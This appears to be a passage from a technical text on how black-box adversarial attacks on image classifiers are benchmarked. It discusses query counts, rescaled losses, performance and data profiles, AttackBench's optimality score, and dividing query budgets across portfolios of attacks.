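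BlackboxBench reports mean and median queries over successful attacks only, which affects some of its conclusions. Zheng and colleagues observe that most score-based attacks from before 2022 improved either the success rate or the query count, but not both. The averaging could produce part of this pattern, since an attack that begins to succeed on difficult images adds long runs to its average. They also find that adversarial training lowers success rates but leaves query counts about the same as on an ordinary network. If the images that became harder to attack are now failures, their queries are left out of the count, so it is unlikely to change much.

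One way to compare how hard networks are to attack is to divide m, the average number of queries in successful attacks, by the success rate p. Suppose half of the attacks on one network succeed, using 1,000 queries on average, and all attacks on another succeed, using 2,500 on average. The ratio is 2,000 for the first network and 2,500 for the second, so the second looks more robust even though every attack on it succeeded. With a budget of 10,000 queries per attack, the expected running times are 11,000 and 2,500 queries, which reverses the order.

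### Images far from the decision boundary

Some images resisted every attack in BlackboxBench or took very many queries. Zheng and colleagues sorted the ImageNet images by the number of queries needed to attack them on ResNet-50, picked examples from the hard, medium and easy groups, and mapped the predicted class on a plane around each one. The hard images lay far from the decision boundary, while the easy ones lay close to it, often with several other classes nearby.

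This evidence is visual, with no reported correlation between measured distance and queries. It agrees with the rough estimate for random subspaces, in which the number of dimensions an attacker needs grows with the square of the distance to the boundary. A suite could use a gradient attack to estimate this distance for every image, then report results separately for images near the boundary and images far from it. A single average would depend on how many of each the sample contains.

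A sample of 1,000 images seems large enough to keep that mix stable. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets with one image per class, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They also calculate that the standard deviation between sets of 1,000 images can't exceed about 1.6 percentage points for a success rate, or 158 for a mean query count under a budget of 10,000.

Attacks tested on the same images with the same budget can still be tuned unequally. Zheng and colleagues used each attack's published settings where these existed and otherwise searched for reasonable ones, so only some attacks ran with settings from a closely matching task.

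### Scaled losses and ranks

Unlike a loss, a success rate has the same meaning on every network. A suite of general optimisation problems may include one with losses near 0.01 and another with losses in the thousands, so the losses have to be rescaled before averaging.

Nevergrad, the library that supplied the evolution strategies for the 2019 attacks on ImageNet, has its own benchmark suite. *Black-Box Optimization Revisited* (Meunier, Rakotoarison and colleagues, 2020) combines the suite's results in two ways. The first rescales the loss on each problem linearly to between 0 and 1 and averages over problems. The second calculates how often each method beats each other method and ranks methods by their average winning frequency.

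The usual way to rescale is to give the best method in the comparison 0 and the worst 1. If L(p, a) is the final loss of method a on problem p, where lower is better, the scaled loss is

s(p, a) = [ L(p, a) − min_b L(p, b) ] / [ max_b L(p, b) − min_b L(p, b) ].

The minimum and maximum are taken over all the methods in the comparison, so adding or removing one can change the scores of all the others. In the following example, which uses two benchmark problems, methods A and B are tied until method C is added.

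| Method | Loss, problem 1 | Loss, problem 2 | Mean scaled loss without C | Mean scaled loss with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| C | 11 | 1.5 | – | 0.75 |

C's poor result on problem 1 widens the scale there from 1 unit to 10. This shrinks B's deficit on that problem from 1 to 0.1, while A's deficit on problem 2 stays at 1. B now appears ten times better than A, although neither has changed. The choice of third method can therefore determine which of the two ranks first. If C's losses had been 1.5 and 11, A would have scored 0.05 and B 0.5.

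Ranks remove the influence of extreme losses but still depend on which methods are compared. Suppose A beats B on three problems out of five. A's mean rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. If a third method is added that comes last on those three problems and between B and A on the other two, A's mean rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now ranks ahead of A.

The average winning frequency has the same weakness, because without ties it is only another way of writing the mean rank. With k methods,

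mean rank of a = 1 + (k − 1)·(1 − w_a),

where w_a is a's average winning frequency. In the example, A's frequency is 0.6 with or without the third method, while B's rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The individual comparison is unaffected, since A still beats B on 60% of the problems. Nevergrad's charts show these pairwise frequencies as well as the ranking, so a reader interested in two particular methods can look them up directly.

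Ranks and winning frequencies ignore the size of a win. An attack that uses one query fewer than another on each of nine images, but 9,000 more on the tenth, has a winning frequency of 90%.

### What Nevergrad's rankings say about attacks

The main results table of *Black-Box Optimization Revisited* covers 21 collections of problems, including standard test functions, games, rocket design, power systems and travelling-salesman problems, but none consists of attacks on a classifier. *Log-normal Mutations and their Use in Detecting Surreptitious Fake Images* (Labiad, Bäck and colleagues, 2024), a later study that used Nevergrad, attacked detectors of AI-generated images, but in an experiment separate from its benchmarks.

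Their benchmark results also show that a summary can depend on which algorithms are compared. The log-normal method, which changes a random number of variables and adapts that number during the search, beat Nevergrad's automatic selector on 17 of 41 benchmarks and did better than half of all the algorithms on 29. Adding a few weak algorithms to each benchmark could raise the second figure but not the first.

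An optimiser's rank on general problems is a poor guide to how well it performs in attacks. On Nevergrad's test functions with 50 or more variables, CMA-ES ranked 18th of 19 methods, and the strongest rival to the automatic selector was a (1+1) strategy. In the 2019 targeted attacks on ImageNet, which had thousands of variables, CMA-ES clearly beat the Cauchy (1+1) strategy.

The automatic selector, which chooses an optimiser from features such as the number of variables and the budget, is another example. Its published outline has a rule for one-at-a-time queries: any problem with more than 7 variables and more than 6,000 evaluations gets CMA-ES for half the budget and Powell's method for the other half. An attack with 7,500 tile values and 10,000 queries falls under this rule, yet Powell's method on its own failed on 93% of images in the 2019 experiment. Starting from the point CMA-ES reached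 would help Powell's method, but its 5,000 queries would still be fewer than one per variable.

Nevergrad's *Examples of benchmarks* uses independent runs for each budget on a plot, so a method that leads at several consecutive budgets is less likely to owe its lead to one lucky run. The same practice would suit attack benchmarks well.

### Performance profiles

Instead of averaging losses, a suite can count how many problems each method solves and how quickly. Let t(p, a) be the number of queries method a needs to solve problem p, infinite if it fails. A performance profile divides this cost by that of the fastest method on the same problem,

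r(p, a) = t(p, a) / min_b t(p, b),

and plots the share of problems on which the ratio is at most α:

ρ_a(α) = (number of problems with r(p, a) ≤ α) / (number of problems).

At α = 1, the profile gives the share of problems on which *a* was fastest or tied for fastest. At very large α, it gives the share that *a* solved at all. Dividing by the fastest time prevents a few problems that are slow for every optimiser from dominating the result.

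But the fastest time depends on which attacks are compared. The table shows a constructed example with five images. C could be an attack whose substitute model happens to suit the first three.

| Attack | Queries, images 1 to 3 | Queries, images 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 each | 100 each |
| B | 100 each | 300 each |
| C | 10 each | 1,000 each |

When only A and B are compared, B is within a factor of two of the fastest on 60% of the images and A on 40%. Adding C leaves A at 40% but drops B to zero, because C is ten times as fast as B on the three images where B had been faster than A. The ranking of A and B reverses, although their query counts have not changed.

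*A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Gould and Scott, 2016) demonstrates this problem with an artificial example and data from a real application. It concludes that a performance profile can identify the method most often close to the best, but can't reliably rank the others. Comparing those requires removing the leader and redrawing the profile. In a suite like BlackboxBench, this would mean leaving out MCG and PRGF before comparing the Square Attack with SignHunter.

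### Data profiles

Moré and Wild (2009), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, proposed data profiles for users with a limited number of function evaluations. A data profile shows the share of problems solved within a budget, after dividing the budget by the size of the problem:

d_a(κ) = (number of problems with t(p, a)/(n_p + 1) ≤ κ) / (number of problems).

Here n_p is the number of variables in problem p. Estimating one gradient by one-sided differences takes n_p + 1 evaluations, so κ measures the budget in gradient estimates. The formula does not use any other method's query count.

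The pool can still enter through the definition of "solved". Moré and Wild count a problem as solved when a method has achieved a share 1 − τ of the best reduction that any method in the comparison achieved:

L(z) ≤ L_best + τ·(L(x) − L_best),

where x is the starting point and L_best is the lowest loss found by anyone within the budget. Take τ = 0.1 and the margin by which the right class leads, which starts at 10. Attack A lowers it to −0.5, so the classifier is now wrong. If the best attack in the pool reaches −1, the target is 0.1 and A has solved the problem. If a new attack reaches −10, the target drops to −8 and A has failed, although it still fools the classifier.

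Attacks do not need such a target, because the change of class provides a natural one. The data profile is then the curve of success against queries, with the horizontal axis rescaled. Royer's direct-search experiment used a target loss instead, which has the drawbacks already described.

The rescaling is doubtful for attacks too. A budget of 10,000 queries corresponds to κ = 3.3 on a 32×32 colour image and κ = 0.07 on a 224×224 one. On the larger image, κ rises to 1.3 if the attacker searches a 50×50 grid of tiles in three colour channels. Two attacks with different search spaces could therefore have different profiles even if they always used the same number of queries.

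More pixels don't always make an attack harder. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and found that untargeted ℓ∞ attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. With a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, more pixels allow a larger total effect, which can outweigh the larger search space. Dividing queries by n + 1 may therefore adjust for extra difficulty that larger images don't have.

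### Scores that don't depend on the pool

A method's success rate at a fixed ε and Q depends only on its own results, so adding another method to the comparison does not change it. In the five-image example, A succeeds on 40% of the images and B on 60% within 100 queries, whether or not C is included. The same is true of the full success curve, the all-run average, the expected running time, and the median distance of a label-only attack after Q queries.

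These scores still depend on the choice of images and networks. A suite of nine ordinary networks and one robust one mostly measures speed on easy tasks, and averaging over all ten implicitly gives the robust network a weight of 10%. Networks on which every attack succeeds do not help distinguish the optimisers by success rate.

A suite can put different problems on one scale by fixing the end points in advance. For example, it could count the success rate of random noise with the same query budget as 0 and that of a specified gradient attack as 1. A query attack scoring above 1 would then be a sign of gradient masking. The scale fails when the two reference rates are close together, as they can be when the perturbation limit is loose.

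### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) scores gradient-based attacks on a scale with one fixed end point and one that depends on the pool of attacks compared. Earlier papers had often run these attacks with different settings and amounts of computation. Tests of 102 implementations of 20 attacks revealed five programming errors and large differences between versions of the same attack.

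AttackBench counts every forward pass (computing the output) and backward pass (computing the gradient), and stops an attack that reaches the common limit. It keeps the smallest successful perturbation found along the way, since many implementations return only the last one. The accuracy left at limit ε is then

ρ_a(ε) = (number of images classified correctly without an attack and not fooled by a within ε) / (number of images).

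A stronger attack has a lower curve. To score the whole curve, Cinà and colleagues build a reference by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. Let ε₀ be the limit at which this reference has fooled the classifier on every image, let ρ(0) be the accuracy without an attack, and let A_a and A_ref be the areas under the two curves from 0 to ε₀. The optimality of attack a is

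ξ_a = [ ρ(0)·ε₀ − A_a ] / [ ρ(0)·ε₀ − A_ref ].

An attack scores 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀ and 1 if it matches the smallest known perturbation on every image. If accuracy without an attack is 90%, ε₀ is 1, and the areas under the accuracy curves are 0.45 for the attack and 0.30 for the reference, the optimality is (0.90 − 0.45)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 0.75.

The area equals the mean distance to the closest misclassified image found, where failures and distances above ε₀ count as ε₀. It therefore treats distance the same way the all-run average treats queries.

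Optimality depends less on which attacks are in the pool than min-max scaling does, because adding a weak attack can't change the other attacks' scores. The reference changes only when a new attack finds a smaller perturbation than all the others on at least one image. When this happens, Cinà and colleagues recalculate every score from stored curves, without rerunning the old attacks.

A strong new attack can still change the order of existing attacks once scores are averaged over networks. Suppose the numerator of the formula is 0.6 and 0.3 for attack A on two networks, 0.4 and 0.45 for B, and 0.6 and 0.5 for the reference. A's mean optimality is 0.80 and B's is 0.78. If a new attack raises the reference on the first network to 0.8 and leaves ε₀ unchanged, A's mean drops to 0.675 and B's to 0.70, because A's advantage on the first network now counts for less. AttackBench's ranking can therefore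 change when its reference does, though large changes should be rarer with over 100 implementations in the pool than in a comparison of five.

An evaluator could score derivative-free attacks in the same way. Label-only attacks suit the formula best, because they already search for the smallest perturbation. A score-based attack with a fixed ε would need a separate run for each value of ε, and the queries from all these runs should count. On a model with usable gradients, the evaluator could use strong gradient attacks as a reference to measure how far a query attack remains from the best known result. Most new query attacks would leave that reference nearly unchanged.

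### One budget for several attacks

The reference in AttackBench combines the successes of many attacks, each with its own full budget, so no single evaluation could afford it. In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, asked how close an evaluator can come with one total budget Q divided among several attacks. If attack a receives q_a passes, the problem is to

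maximise mean optimality(q) subject to Σ q_a ≤ Q and q_a ≤ 1,000 for every a.

There are far too many ways to divide the passes among attacks to try them all. Scionis and colleagues start with nothing allocated and repeatedly choose the increase that adds the most optimality per extra pass. Restarts and runs that target particular wrong classes count as separate attacks, each with its own share. With 4,000 passes per image under an ℓ∞ limit, this procedure gave 800 to FMN and the other 3,200 to two versions of projected gradient descent and their restarts.

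The divisions were chosen on 17 robust networks and tested on 13 others, where mean optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points. With 12,000 passes, the new combination had at least as high an optimality as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 12 of the 13 test networks under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack works at one perturbation limit at a time, so its curve was interpolated from runs at ten limits, which makes the comparison approximate.

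At the usual ℓ∞ limit, AutoAttack did slightly better than the combination, leaving accuracy 0.2 points lower on average. The combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 networks. AutoAttack also used at most about 6,700 passes per image on these networks. The combination is useful mainly because it covers all limits and lets the evaluator choose how much computation to use.

AutoAttack includes the query-based Square Attack, but the pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contains only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is therefore unreliable for defences that mask gradients. They note that query attacks could be added to the pool if everyone agreed on a common unit for attack budgets.

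Counting the budget in passes favours gradient attacks. The cap of 1,000 passes per attack allows 500 gradient steps, but only a sixth of the 6,144 queries needed to estimate one CIFAR-10 gradient by central differences. If the selection procedure learned from networks with good gradients, it would probably give query attacks none of the budget under this cap. Evaluators include query attacks for networks whose gradients are misleading, so they would have to put some networks with masked gradients in the training set or reserve a share of the budget for query attacks in advance.

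### Portfolios of derivative-free attacks

An attacker with only queries can divide a budget too. Let T(i, a) be the number of queries attack a needs on image i. If attack a gets q_a queries and the shares add up to at most Q, the portfolio's success rate is

S = (number of images with T(i, a) ≤ q_a for at least one a) / (number of images).

Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of images within 2,000 queries and 65% within 10,000. The attacker could instead stop A after 2,000 queries and use the other 8,000 for attack B. This portfolio beats A alone if B solves a further 12% of the images, for a total of 72%, but not if B solves only a further 3%, for a total of 63%. A portfolio therefore helps when one attack has levelled off and another succeeds on different images.

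Separate success rates don't show how many images both attacks fool. Two attacks that each fool 60% of images could together fool anywhere from 60% to 100%. If an evaluator stores T(i, a), the number of queries attack a needs to fool image i, they can calculate the result of any division of the query budget between attacks without new queries. The exceptions are attacks that plan for a particular budget, such as the Square Attack. The chosen division needs testing on new images and networks, as in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

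In the published combinations of label-only attacks, each attack has its own query budget. Duwe and colleagues took the best of five attacks on each image and gave every attack 30,000 queries, so the combination had a budget of 150,000. Its smaller distances are evidence that the attacks complement each other, but a combination limited to 30,000 queries in total might do no better than DACES alone.

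Meunier and colleagues describe two other ways to combine optimisers, which their automatic selector uses on general problems. The selector can run several optimisers for a while and continue with only the best. A score-based attacker could do the same by comparing losses after a few hundred queries, although the early leader may be the wrong choice if another optimiser would later overtake it. The selector can also run optimisers in sequence, each starting from the best point so far. For label-only attacks, the Triangle Attack would be a good candidate to go first because it led early in the DACES comparison. HopSkipJump could then take over, since it can start from any misclassified image, but Duwe and colleagues did not test this sequence.

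The attacks in a portfolio should differ in how they search. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that gradient masking affects query attacks that estimate gradients from finite differences, as well as attacks with full access to the model. NES and bandits could therefore fail on the same defended model, so combining them would give little protection against that failure. A random search such as the Square Attack would complement either one better.

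BlackboxBench gives some support to mixing methods. In targeted label-only attacks on defended ImageNet networks, with up to 100,000 queries, the random searches RayS and SFA succeeded on more than 70% of images under every defence tested. QEBA and two related gradient estimators succeeded on around 40%, and two older estimators, OPT and Sign-OPT, often failed on every image.

On easy tasks, one attack is enough. For example, the Square Attack almost always succeeded in untargeted attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, so a portfolio of attacks could add little.
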